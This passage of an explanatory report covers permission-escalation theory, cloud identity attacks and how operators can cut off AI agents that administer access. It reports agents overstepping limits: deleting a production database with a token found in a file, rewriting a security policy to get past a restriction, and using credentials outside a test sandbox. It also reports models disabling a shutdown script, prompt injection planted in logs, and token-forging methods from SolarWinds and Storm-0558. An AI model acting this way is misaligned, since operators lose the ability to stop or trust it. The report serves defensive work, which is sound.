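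- Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
- The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject holds over itself.
- The machine's current state becomes another such right, held by the subject at the machine's current position.
- Each rule becomes a command that checks for the right state and symbol, deletes them and enters the new ones. When the machine reaches the end of the used tape, the command also creates a new subject.

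At most one command can have any effect at a time, so the permission system simulates the machine step by step. The right representing the machine's final state leaks if and only if the machine stops. An algorithm that could always detect leaks could therefore also determine whether any machine stops, which no algorithm can do. Harrison and colleagues add that choosing a different algorithm for each system would not help, because for one particular set of commands, no algorithm can detect leaks from every starting matrix.

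In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found two errors in the 1976 paper, but its main theorem still holds. They also proved that the question remains undecidable for a particular right, subject and object. An operator faces this narrower question when checking whether a particular agent can gain a particular right over a particular issuer.

### Cases that a program can decide

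The question becomes decidable when the commands are simpler. If each one performs a single basic operation, a shortest sequence that leaks a right cannot be very long. UC Davis' *Lecture 2, April 1* (2026) gives this bound for leaks into cells that lacked the right at the start:

length ≤ *n*(*s* + 1)(*o* + 1) + 1

*n* is the number of rights, *s* the number of subjects and *o* the number of objects. Four rights and five identities that are both subjects and objects give 4 × 6 × 6 + 1 = 145 commands. A program could in principle try every sequence up to that length, though faster methods exist. Harrison and colleagues considered this case unrealistic, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations. Among other errors, Tripunitara and Li found that the analysis of this case had wrongly ignored deletions, and they supplied a corrected proof.

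Forbidding the creation of new subjects and objects also makes the question decidable, but computing the answer may take impractically long. If deletion is forbidden instead, a program can decide the question when each command checks only one right, but not in general when commands check two, according to UC Davis' *April 7, 2017 Outline* (2017). Assigning a role to a new AWS machine requires two permissions at once, so an accurate model of AWS would not fit the one-right case.

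The take-grant model gets further by fixing the rules in advance. It represents a system as a graph whose arrows carry rights, and Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, gives four ways to change it:

- **Take:** a subject with the "take" right over another can acquire any right the other has.
- **Grant:** a subject with the "grant" right over another can give it any right it has itself.
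- **Create:** a subject can create something new and hold any rights over it.
- **Remove:** a subject can give up its own rights.

Assuming a role resembles taking permissions, and editing another identity's policy resembles granting them. One difference is that an AWS identity may be able to grant permissions it lacks. Kubernetes, a system for running software in containers, normally prevents this.

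*A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) gives a test for whether a subject can gain a right in this model, with a running time proportional to the size of the graph. When every point in the graph is an active subject, a subject can gain a right if another subject already has it and a chain of take or grant arrows connects the two. The arrows may point either way, because two cooperating subjects can pass rights against the direction of an arrow through an object that one of them creates.

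The test assumes that everyone cooperates, which makes its result unhelpful for the five identities. Admin is connected to all the others because it can edit them, so the test shows that Agent could gain Admin's rights. That is true, since Admin could hand them over, but the operator wants to know what Agent can get without Admin's help.

Snyder's test for theft is closer to that question. It checks whether a subject can gain a right that no original holder grants to anyone. Theft is possible only if the subject can gain the "take" right over a holder. None of the five has that right over Admin, so the agent cannot steal what Admin alone can do. Deploy in effect has the take right over Issuer, because it can edit the trust policy. A chain connects Deploy to Agent, so the agent can steal the right to issue tokens, as the search also found.

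The theft test still lets other subjects cooperate, so Snyder also worked out the smallest number that must take part. In an example from the UC Davis lecture, at least four subjects must act to transfer a right. The most urgent paths to close are those that need only the agent and the identities it controls. Paths that need another person or program are also unsafe, because the agent might persuade or deceive them. Snyder made a similar point in 1980, when he allowed the holder of a right to take part in a theft in other ways because someone might have tricked the holder.

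### What the theory means for a real cloud

The 1976 theorem shows that no single method works for every permission system, but it does not rule out checking a particular company's AWS account. Harrison and colleagues compare this to a problem in programming language design. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but there is a test that can confirm that a large class of grammars are unambiguous. A grammar that fails the test may or may not be ambiguous. Most programming languages have a grammar that passes.

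The cautious search for escalation paths also errs on the safe side, since it counts every doubtful connection as real and may report a path that would fail in practice. If the list of connections is complete and the search finds no path to the issuer or to any other lasting access, renewal separation holds. A company can also design its permissions so that the search finds no such path, much as language designers choose grammars that pass the test. *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis, concludes that an extended take-grant model can find security flaws in existing systems.

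In practice, the incomplete list of known paths is a bigger obstacle than undecidability. AWS keeps adding services, and each may bring new ways to act as another identity. Of the 65 paths in Datadog's catalogue in December 2025, 27 were missing from every open-source tool that Datadog Security Labs evaluated. Hu and Khurshid compared four existing detectors against their own five categories and found that no detector fully covered any category.

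haitmg.pl's *5 AWS IAM Privesc Scanners vs 57 Paths* (2026) reports a wide spread among five scanners:

| Scanner | Paths found, out of 57 |
|---|---|
| cloud-audit | 53 |
| Prowler | 37 |
| Cloudsplaining | 20 |
| PMapper | 19 |
| CloudFox | 4 |

cloud-audit's developer wrote the comparison, and 25 of the 57 paths come from that tool's own catalogue. Of the other 32, Prowler found the most, with 31, and cloud-audit found 28. No scanner found every path, so a clean result from one scanner is weak evidence that an agent has no path.

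*Discovering New AWS Privilege Escalation Paths with an AI-Driven Workflow* (Art, 2026) presents 17 new paths. An agent that administers AWS might find such a path before its operator's scanner checks for it.

### Automated checks on new policies

Scanners examine a whole account. Other tools check a single policy before it takes effect, which suits an organisation whose agents propose many changes. AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes three such checks: one for new access compared with an existing policy, one for specific permissions the organisation has listed, and one for public access to a resource.

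The test for new access compares two policies mathematically. AWS translates both into logical statements, and a solver determines whether the new policy allows anything that the old one does not:

pass if everything the new policy allows, the old policy also allows

In an example from AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*, the old policy lets people start and stop only the machines labelled with their own user name. The new policy leaves out that condition, so the check fails. A text comparison would also reveal the missing line, but the solver can show that two differently worded policies allow the same things.

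An organisation can also compare a proposed policy with a reference policy that allows everything except a few dangerous actions. The proposal fails only if it allows one of those actions. AWS's example forbids passing sensitive roles to other services, because a developer who is allowed to create roles could otherwise create a path to privilege escalation, perhaps by accident.

These checks are more reliable than a tired reviewer at assessing a single policy, but renewal separation depends on the combined effect of many policies. In the company with five identities, a new version of Agent's policy that changes nothing would pass, even though the path to Issuer already exists. If someone gave Report permission to assume Deploy, the check would flag new access but would not show that the permission completes a path to Issuer. When the agent changes the reporting function's code, there is no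 new policy to check.

The results also depend on what the organisation configures the checks to look for. AWS offers a sample reference policy against escalation but warns that it does not cover every action an attacker could use, and that the checks cannot determine whether another account belongs to the same organisation. The organisation could use the checks as one filter for an agent's proposals, then run the full search on the account as it would look after the change. The agent should not be able to edit the reference policy or the list of forbidden actions, since it could then approve its own changes.

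### Default roles in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's service for running AI agents. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, examined a starter toolkit that sets up an agent and automatically creates a role for it. The default role let the agent read and change the stored memory of every AgentCore agent in the account, start any of those agents, download any software image in the account's registry, and use every code interpreter.

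A code interpreter is a separate environment where an agent can run programs. If the interpreter has its own role, the code runs with that role's permissions instead of the agent's. An agent with few permissions could therefore find an interpreter with a powerful role and run code there. In the search, this adds an arrow from the agent to the interpreter's role, even though the agent has no permission to assume that role or edit any policy.

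Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* also concludes that anyone who can use an interpreter can effectively assume its role, and finds that this is harder to control than access to an ordinary role. AgentCore did not let the owner of an interpreter attach a policy listing who may use it, so a company had to set such limits for the whole organisation. AWS also did not log interpreter use by default, so an operator who relied on standard logs might not see that an agent had acted under another role.

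Unit 42 combined several of the default permissions into an attack. Reading another agent's memory requires that agent's identifier, which is hard to guess, but the researchers could download the agent's software image and find the identifier in a file inside. An attacker who had taken over one agent could then read the other agent's conversations or plant false information in its memory. The permission to download images looks unrelated to memory but exposed the identifier, which illustrates why the search should include information an agent can read as well as permissions it can change.

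Unit 42 reported the problem in November 2025. In January 2026, AWS told the researchers that the automatically created roles do not follow the principle of least privilege and "should never be used in a production system". It also added a warning to the documentation that the roles are for development and testing. Both AWS and Unit 42 recommend writing a narrower role, but the warning does not protect companies that keep the default.

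Unit 42 studied what an attacker could do with a compromised agent, and did not report that an agent had used these permissions on its own. The permissions also don't automatically break renewal separation, because an agent whose token has expired can no longer call an interpreter. But before its token expires, the agent could use an interpreter whose role can issue credentials, or leave instructions with another agent that the operator leaves running.

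### Escalation through another agent

An agent with permission to start another agent may gain write access to policies in a way that a search of those policies misses. A program with little access can get one with more access to act for it, which security researchers call a confused deputy attack. An agent that administers permissions is an obvious target, because other agents may have good reasons to request access from it. If it grants their requests without checking them, each of those agents can in effect edit policies.

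*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates such an attack in a simulated home. A user installs a web search agent with hidden instructions to ask for the front door to be opened before each search. The search agent cannot operate the lock, but it sends the request to all the other agents, and the one that controls the lock opens the door.

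The SEAGENT paper defines privilege escalation more broadly than the AWS literature does, as any action beyond the minimum needed for the user's task. By this definition, an agent can escalate without gaining a new permission. SEAGENT, the defence the paper proposes, tracks how information moves between users, agents, tools and databases. People and a language model label each tool in advance, for example by how sensitive its actions are and whether its output is trustworthy. Before a tool runs, SEAGENT checks the information flow that led to the call against a set of rules. One rule blocks a sensitive change if unverified outside information came earlier in the flow, and another blocks an unverified agent from using a sensitive tool, even through a trusted agent.

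Ji and colleagues measured how often attackers succeeded by planting instructions in what an agent reads. On AgentDojo, a benchmark with 74 tools for tasks such as banking and office work, attacks succeeded 39.1 percent of the time against an unprotected agent, 0.8 percent of the time against the earlier defence IsolateGPT, and never against SEAGENT. SEAGENT also stopped every attack on an extended version of InjecAgent, a benchmark with 80 tools. Poisoned documents in that benchmark misled the unprotected agent in about 50 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the type of harm.

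In the main test of ordinary use, SEAGENT wrongly blocked only two tasks, both of which involved a sensitive action after a Wikipedia search. In a separate test with its memory component switched on, correct tool use fell from 73.0 to 68.3 percent on average, and from 74.4 to 50.0 percent on tasks with two tools. The evidence on confused deputies is more limited, because the researchers had no large benchmark for them and relied on a case study, in which SEAGENT stopped the message from opening the door. They did not enforce the rules in their tests of ordinary work by several agents, so those results do not show how often SEAGENT would block legitimate cooperation.

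SEAGENT would be hard to use with an agent that administers access, because such an agent often has to change a permission after reading error logs or support requests that contain text from outside. Under the labels in its published rules, SEAGENT could block that sequence. If an operator labeled the logs as trustworthy to avoid this, an attacker who could write to them would get past the rule. SEAGENT also allows any action that no rule forbids, so a missing rule leaves a security gap. In AWS, which refuses any request that no policy allows, a missing permission only stops something from working.

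SEAGENT also assumes that agents escalate their privileges only when hostile input prompts them to. This excludes an agent that widens its own access just to finish a repair. Some of the rules might still catch it, for instance if it had read unverified text during the repair. But an agent that had read only trusted logs could edit its own policy without triggering any of the published rules, so the operator would still need limits in the access system itself.

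## Write access to the system that issues credentials

The agent in the company with five identities could reach Issuer. An agent that controls an issuer can usually renew its own access and also act as any identity that other systems recognise, because those systems accept whatever the issuer signs.

### How an issuer vouches for an identity

An issuer has two mathematically related keys. It signs with the private key and publishes the public key, which anyone can use to check a signature but not to create one. A typical login has four steps:

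1. A person or program proves its identity to the issuer, for example with a password.
2. The issuer writes a short statement with the identity's name, the service it wants to use and an expiry time, then signs it.
3. The person or program sends the signed statement to the service.
4. The service checks the signature against a list of public keys it trusts, then reads the rest.

Many companies connect their own login system to cloud services in this way, using a standard called Security Assertion Markup Language (SAML). The service's decision amounts to:

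token accepted = a trusted key signed it, and it names this service, and it has not expired

A service that receives a token usually does not check with the issuer that it issued the token. This keeps logins fast, but a forged token with a valid signature works as well as a real one. Whoever signs the token also chooses its contents, including the name and the expiry time.

### Key, trust list and host

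An agent could gain control of an issuer through routine maintenance. Many companies run Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS), Microsoft software that signs SAML tokens. Replacing its signing certificate, connecting the login systems of newly acquired companies and patching the server can each give an agent a different kind of control.

An agent that replaces the token-signing certificate may be able to copy its private key and then sign tokens on any computer, without contacting the issuer again. According to CISA's *Rotate Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS) Certificates*, these certificates typically last one year by default, so a company whose tokens expire after an hour may still trust a stolen key for months.

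Many issuers accept statements signed by other issuers, an arrangement called federation. An agent that connects login systems edits the list of trusted issuers. Someone who can edit that list can add their own issuer, with a key they created, without compromising the company's real signing key. The US National Security Agency's advisory *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020) describes attackers who set up a fake sign-on system.

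An agent that patches the server often has administrator rights on it, which can lead to both other kinds of control. The security firm Mandiant advises treating the signing key as compromised once an attacker has SYSTEM access, the most powerful kind on a Windows computer, according to SecurityBrief US. Even if nobody can copy the key, a program on the server may be able to request signatures made with it.

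All three are stronger than the power to renew. Suppose an operator stops renewing an agent's token at 14:20. If the agent can only renew, the operator can disable its account. If it has the signing key, it can make a token for a different account. Revoking that token does not prevent the agent from making another, and a shorter TTL has no effect because the agent writes the expiry times itself. The bound on residual access time becomes:

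residual access time ≤ time until every service stops trusting the key + remaining life of anything the agent obtained with forged tokens

For an agent that added a trusted source, the first term is the time until someone removes that source. The second term has no limit if the agent used a forged administrator token to create a permanent credential, such as an AWS access key.

### Forged tokens in the SolarWinds campaign

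Human attackers have used this kind of control in at least two large breaches. The first began with Orion, a network monitoring product from SolarWinds. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* notes that administrators commonly gave Orion extensive privileges so it could monitor their whole network.

Attackers, whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, hid a backdoor in Orion's software updates. Microsoft (2020) describes how they then created valid SAML tokens, either by stealing an organisation's signing certificate or by adding or changing a federation trust. The tokens gave them access to cloud services such as email.

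The attackers also prepared for the loss of the signing key. CISA observed them adding their own credentials to existing applications in victims' cloud accounts, and replacing the key would not have removed those credentials. CISA's *Detecting Post-Compromise Threat Activity in Microsoft Cloud Environments* reports that in some cases the attackers created temporary applications to give existing ones more permissions, possibly to make the changes harder to trace.

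The US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) dates the breach of SolarWinds itself to January 2019 or earlier. Customers could download the infected updates from late March to early June 2020, and the attackers had access to some victims' systems for several months before anyone noticed. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received an infected update and that the attackers went on to compromise fewer than 100 of them. Nine federal agencies were among the victims. These figures cover the whole campaign, so they do not show how many organisations had their tokens forged.

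The discovery began in November 2020, when the security company FireEye detected an intrusion into its own systems, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*. Microsoft also noticed unusual SAML tokens signed with its customers' own certificates.

A company can look for forged tokens by comparing the logins its cloud service accepted with its issuer's record of the tokens it issued. If a login has no matching record, someone may have forged the token. CISA also recommends looking for tokens with unusually long lives, such as 24 hours where one hour is normal. But comparing records would probably miss an agent that controls the host and has the issuer create tokens in the ordinary way, since each would leave a normal record. The records may also be gone, since Microsoft's standard government and enterprise licences kept audit logs for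 only 90 days at the time, less than the length of some of these intrusions.

SolarWinds was not an isolated case. Microsoft reports that its incident responders have dealt with several thefts of signing certificates from companies' federation servers.

### The stolen key in the Storm-0558 intrusion

In 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used one of Microsoft's own keys to break into Exchange Online. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US investigation, describes the group as affiliated with China. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021. But it replaced these keys by hand, and stopped doing so in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. No automated alert warned staff about the age of the keys still in use.

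A consumer key should not have given access to government mailboxes. But Microsoft had begun to publish its consumer and enterprise keys through a common service, and had not properly updated its token-checking software to distinguish between the two kinds of key. The enterprise email system therefore accepted tokens signed with the consumer key, which gave the group access to essentially any account in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. *Compromised Microsoft Key*, by the cloud security company Wiz, concludes that the key could also sign tokens for several other types of application. Microsoft found no evidence that the group had used it for those.

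The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. It reached 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, including that of the US commerce secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department's security team found the intrusion through a rule it had written to raise an alert when an unfamiliar application opened a mailbox. The rule relied on a detailed log that Microsoft then provided only with a more expensive licence, which few if any other victims had bought. The department alerted Microsoft on 16 June 2023. Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and took ten days to realise that someone was signing tokens with its key.

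Nine months after the discovery, Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key. It had investigated 46 hypotheses and had to correct its public statement that the key probably leaked in a file saved after a software crash. An operator who suspects that an agent has copied a signing key may also be unable to find out how, and then cannot be sure that a replacement key is safe from the same exposure.

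### What an organisation has to replace

When Microsoft revoked the key, it also had to clear stored data from other systems so they would stop accepting credentials derived from it. It fixed the flaw in its token checks and replaced other signing keys using infrastructure it considered safer. Storm-0558 soon tried to get back into the same mailboxes by phishing, which suggests the forged tokens no longer worked.

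Recovery is harder when an intruder has controlled the issuer's host or had administrator access elsewhere. In such cases during the SolarWinds campaign, CISA told organisations to treat their entire system of identities and trust relationships as compromised, and to rebuild it. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* tells the organisation to disconnect its network from the internet first. The organisation then resets the password that secures Windows' internal login tickets twice, rebuilds affected computers and changes its other passwords and keys. In the cloud, it reviews federation trusts and isolates the administrator accounts.

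The organisation revokes all Microsoft 365 tokens only after it has secured its privileged accounts. If it revoked them earlier, an intruder who still controlled one of those accounts could get new tokens.

| What the agent controlled | What the operator has to replace or remove |
|---|---|
| Signing key | The key, and every copy of the old public key that services still trust |
| Trusted identity sources | Every source the agent added or changed |
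| Host | The server, and every key that it held |
| Any of these | Sessions, accounts and application credentials obtained with forged tokens |

The last row is the hardest to complete, because the operator has to find everything the agent created while it could act as anyone. Microsoft's *Advice for incident responders on recovery from systemic identity compromise* (2020) says this takes a detailed investigation and knowledge of how intruders keep access. Even after the SolarWinds clean-up, GAO warned that the attackers might still have undiscovered access to some networks.

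### Shared blueprints in Microsoft Entra

An agent may be able to renew other agents' access without controlling a whole issuer. Microsoft Entra has a separate type of identity for AI agents, called an agent identity, but stores their credentials elsewhere. Agents of the same type are created from a shared template, called a blueprint, and each has its own agent identity. A record called the blueprint principal represents the blueprint in each organisation that uses it.

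Compass Security, a security company that tested the system, explains how an agent gets a token:

1. The blueprint's credential proves the blueprint's identity to Entra.
2. Entra returns an exchange token for one particular agent under that blueprint.
3. The agent identity presents the exchange token to Entra.
4. Entra returns an access token with that agent's permissions.

The blueprint holds the credential, and the agent identity holds the permissions. Semperis, another security company, found that Entra rejects attempts to add a password or certificate directly to an agent identity. This makes stray credentials less likely, and an operator can remove a blueprint's credentials to stop all the agents under it from getting new tokens. But anyone who can add a credential to the blueprint can get new tokens for every agent under it.

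Compass Security demonstrated the problem by using the account of a blueprint's owner to add a new secret that was valid for a year. Each access token lasted only about ten minutes, but an agent could keep using the secret to get new ones until it expired or someone noticed and deleted it. In this case the agent also had permission to assign roles, so the testers could make the owner a Global Administrator.

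In roughly 460 tests of who could change what, Compass Security found that a blueprint's owners and anyone with the Agent ID Administrator or AI Administrator role could add credentials to it. Two permissions for programs also allowed this. Sponsors, the people an organisation names as accountable for an agent, could not add them. The search for escalation paths must therefore include an arrow from everyone who can edit a blueprint's credentials to every agent under that blueprint.

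Microsoft blocks agents from holding the broad permission to edit blueprints, but a preview version of its list of blocked permissions omits the narrower permission to add and remove blueprint credentials. An organisation should therefore check whether Entra blocks that permission too. Semperis was also able to give the AI Administrator role to an agent user, an optional account that lets an agent act like an ordinary user. An agent with that role might be able to renew itself and every other agent in the organisation.

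Disabling a single agent may not be enough either. Compass Security found that whoever holds the blueprint's credential can always create new agents under it. If the organisation has made permissions on the blueprint inheritable, a new agent receives them immediately. These inherited permissions do not appear in a simple query of the agent identity, so a reviewer could overlook them.

A blueprint can also belong to another organisation, such as a software vendor. The vendor then controls the blueprint's credential, and anyone who steals it can create agents in the customer's account with the permissions the customer approved. The customer cannot replace that credential, so it needs a way to block the blueprint.

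Entra's design can still prevent an agent from renewing its own access if a separate program holds the blueprint's credential and requests the exchange tokens. The agent must not be able to read that credential, control the program or edit the blueprint. An agent that administers access should also have its own blueprint, so that nobody can renew its access with a credential leaked from a less sensitive agent.

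### Keys that nobody can copy

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that creates signatures without releasing the private key. *Microsoft AD FS*, a guide from the manufacturer Thales, describes how to keep an AD FS signing key in such a device instead of on the server. Microsoft's *Recovering from systemic identity compromise* advises organisations to assume that an attack on their own servers has exposed any signing certificate stored outside a module. If the key is in a module, an intruder can no longer create signatures once the operator cuts off access to the device.

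A hardware module that holds the issuer's signing key signs whatever an authorised administrator or program requests. An agent that controls the issuer's host could request a token for any identity, with an expiry date years away, and keep it for later. The operator might then have to replace the key even though nobody had copied it.

The module also doesn't protect the list of trusted issuers. CISA points out that someone with administrator access to AD FS can add a new trusted issuer instead of extracting the key. Schneier's *NSA on Authentication Hacks (Related to SolarWinds Breach)* quotes an NSA advisory that describes attackers turning to this method when they could not get the key.

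The Cyber Safety Review Board accepts that conventional hardware security modules may be impractical for some very large services, but recommends keeping those services' keys in isolated systems. Microsoft plans to let only signed code manage its token-signing keys, on systems that allow no backups or crash dumps. This removes many opportunities to copy a key, but the issuer's security then also depends on how that code is approved and installed. An agent that deploys software to those systems could therefore regain control of the keys.

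The board also recommends measures that limit the damage from a stolen key. A provider can replace keys automatically, perhaps every month, which would have made the 2016 key useless long before 2023. It can use a different key for each customer, so that a theft affects only one. It can also record every token it issues and reject any that is missing from the record, as Google does where possible. This check would stop tokens forged elsewhere, but not those an agent creates through the issuer itself. Outside services that rely on the provider's logins cannot use it.

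### Offline roots and separate teams

Certificate authorities, which sign certificates, often have two levels. A root authority signs a certificate for an intermediate authority, which issues certificates for everyday use. Computers trust the root and, through it, the intermediate. The organisation can keep the root's key on a machine that has no network connection and is switched on only to approve or replace an intermediate.

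If an agent takes over the intermediate certificate authority, the operator can revoke the intermediate's certificate and use the root to approve a new one, without changing the trusted root on every computer. The root's key is kept offline, so an agent that works only through the network cannot use it. Until the revocation takes effect, however, the agent can issue certificates for any name the intermediate is allowed to certify. Some programs never check for revoked certificates, and others rely on an old list. The organisation can limit the damage by giving the intermediate's certificate a short validity period and restricting the names it may certify.

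An offline root also does not protect against an agent that manages the computers' lists of trusted roots. The agent could create a new authority and add it to those lists, and the computers would then accept certificates from it. Vault's tools for agents include a function for creating an authority.

An organisation can also have a separate team run the issuer, with its own administrator accounts and servers. The agent can then request tokens but cannot change the issuer's keys, trusted sources or software. This covers all three kinds of control if the separation extends to everything the issuer depends on. If the agent can reset the team's passwords, restore the issuer's backups or manage the cloud account that contains its servers, it may still be able to reach the signing key.

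The separate team can be an outside provider. After SolarWinds, Microsoft recommended that organisations cut the federation trusts between their own networks and the cloud, and manage users in Microsoft's cloud identity service or another external one. This would keep an agent on an organisation's network away from the signing key, but the organisation would then depend on the provider's security. In the Storm-0558 intrusion, the State Department could detect the misuse of Microsoft's key but could not revoke the key.

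## What AI agents with administrative access have done

The people behind the SolarWinds and Storm-0558 intrusions set out to get access and keep it. An AI agent with similar permissions might never use them that way. If it does, the likely causes are a mistake during an assigned task, an attacker manipulating the agent through text it reads, or the agent keeping its access because that helps it reach a goal. All three can leave an operator unable to stop the agent, but they call for different precautions. Removing stray passwords prevents many mistakes, and filtering what the agent reads prevents some manipulation, but an agent with a reason to keep its access might look for any route still open.

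### Mistakes during assigned work

In 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, a company whose customers include car rental businesses, and the backups stored with it. *Company Database Deleted by AI Agent* (Alger, 2026) relays the account of the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it came across a credential that didn't match. To fix the problem, it deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company's infrastructure provider.

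To delete the volume, the agent searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. According to Crane, the token had "blanket authority" over Railway's programming interface, including the power to delete volumes. Railway did not ask for confirmation. The agent had assumed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only the staging environment.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Your company's AI could delete everything in 9 seconds*, writes that an agent "gained elevated permissions", and later calls the company Rabbit OS instead of PocketOS. By Crane's account, nobody's permissions changed. The agent found a token in a file, and that token could already delete volumes. If PocketOS had let the agent's assigned credentials expire to stop it, the token would have kept working until it expired or someone revoked it.

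When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed and had broken its instructions, which included a rule against destructive commands. A language model's explanation of its earlier action is weak evidence of the cause, because the model writes it afterwards in response to the question. The sequence of actions is more informative, and shows that a written rule did not stop the agent from using a credential it could access.

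The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, was involved in a 13-hour interruption to an AWS service in December 2025. According to the newspaper's sources, engineers had let the agent make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error, saying that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that any developer tool could have caused the same problem. The two accounts could both be true, since an agent can choose a bad action that a person's permissions should have blocked. Neither account suggests that Kiro tried to extend its own access.

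VentureBeat (2026) reports an incident that George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, described in a keynote at RSAC's annual security conference. RSAC lists the keynote for 24 March 2026. An AI agent belonging to the chief executive of a Fortune 50 company was trying to fix a problem but lacked the necessary permissions, so it rewrote the company's security policy to remove the restriction. Every identity check passed, and the company discovered the change by accident.

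SiliconANGLE's *AI agents are about to overtake cybersecurity* (2026) has a different version, in which a company gave an agent its security policy to read and the agent promptly rewrote the policy to get around the guardrails. This version doesn't mention a chief executive's agent or a problem that needed fixing. Neither version makes clear whether the policy was a document or a setting that a computer enforced, and what the agent gained depends heavily on which it was.

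Kurtz did not name the companies, and the account is second-hand. *The Crash Test is Over*, Conference Intel's critical review of the keynote, describes the keynote's stories as ones customers told Kurtz at Davos. CrowdStrike also sells products that monitor agents. The story is plausible, but this evidence does not establish exactly what happened or how often such incidents occur.

If VentureBeat's version is right, the agents at PocketOS and at Kurtz's unnamed company both got around an obstacle by using access that already worked. Agents that administer access routinely meet such obstacles because their job includes removing them.

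### Manipulation through logs and tickets

An attacker only needs to send a web server a faulty request to put text into the logs that an operations agent reads, because the server may record part of the request.

*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini et al., 2025) tested an attack on AI agents that investigate application errors. The researchers sent requests designed to cause errors, so that text of their choice ended up in the application's logs and other monitoring data. The text gave a plausible but false explanation of the error and a remedy, such as installing software that the attacker had chosen. When an agent later investigated, it read the explanation and could carry out the remedy. The attack succeeded in most trials and needed no prior knowledge of the target system.

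The planted text only had to look like a diagnosis, which the agent was searching for, rather than an order. By the same method, a false report that a service had failed because its tokens expired too soon could lead an agent to extend the tokens' time to live (TTL), though the researchers did not test that case. They proposed a defence that removes user-supplied text from monitoring data before the agent reads it, and found that it blocked their attacks without making the agents worse at their work. The defence suits logs better than support tickets, because an agent has to read the user's text to handle a ticket.

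Help desks are exposed for that reason. At the same conference, VentureBeat reports, Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks demonstrated an attack through tools the victim trusted, combining Atlassian's connector for AI agents with its help-desk software. Such a demonstration shows that an attack is possible but not how often it would succeed. Benchmarks such as those Ji and colleagues used do measure success rates, but the rates depend heavily on the model and the attack, and few of the tasks involve administering access.

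### Why an agent might keep its access

Theorists predicted the third cause well before agents could act on it. Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system pursuing almost any goal will tend to protect itself and acquire resources unless its designers counteract this, because it can achieve little once it is switched off. Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Turner and colleagues, proved that in many simple environments, the best strategy for most possible goals keeps more options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown.

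For an agent that administers access, the reasoning can be written as follows:

benefit of keeping access = value of finishing the task × (chance of finishing with access − chance of finishing without it)

An agent might be halfway through replacing a company's passwords when its operator stops renewing its token. It can't finish without access, so the benefit of keeping access is the value of finishing the task multiplied by the chance of success. This gives the agent a reason to keep its access even if it doesn't fear shutdown or care about its own survival.

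The main objection is that real agents are not ideal planners with randomly chosen goals. Developers train them to follow instructions and accept correction, which in effect attaches a penalty to breaking a rule. An agent that weighed this penalty against the benefit of keeping its access would break a rule to keep it only if the benefit were larger. The theory gives good reason to expect a benefit in most tasks, but the size of the penalty in a particular model has to be measured.

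In 2025, Palisade Research tested whether AI models would disable a shutdown script. It gave them a series of simple mathematics problems and warned that the computer might shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's codex-mini prevented the shutdown in 47 percent of tests, despite an explicit instruction to allow it even if the task was unfinished. Clearer instructions made this rarer, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still disabled the script.

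The result is direct evidence that a model may interfere with a stop mechanism it can edit, but the reason is less clear. The models were told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. These instructions conflicted, and training that rewards finished tasks could have taught the models to favour the first. This explanation does not require the models to have a general tendency to preserve themselves, but a disabled shutdown script is a problem for the operator whatever the cause. The models are now old, and newer ones may behave better or worse.

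### Credentials outside the sandbox

More recent tests have looked at whether models use credentials they were not given. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from other systems. The models could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. Anthropic counted how often each model used credentials or files outside the sandbox.

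| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files | Approximate number out of 1,800 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% | 702 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 378 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 92 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 59 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 56 |

This behaviour fell sharply from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2, which suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce it. The last two models differ by only about four scenarios, too few to tell them apart.

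Agents should misuse credentials less often in ordinary work than in this test, which gave the models an unusually strong reason to leave the sandbox and made it easy. However, Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Even at a rate far below 3 percent, an agent that runs thousands of tasks a day could misuse credentials regularly. At one task in 10,000, an agent with 5,000 tasks a day would misuse a credential about every other day.

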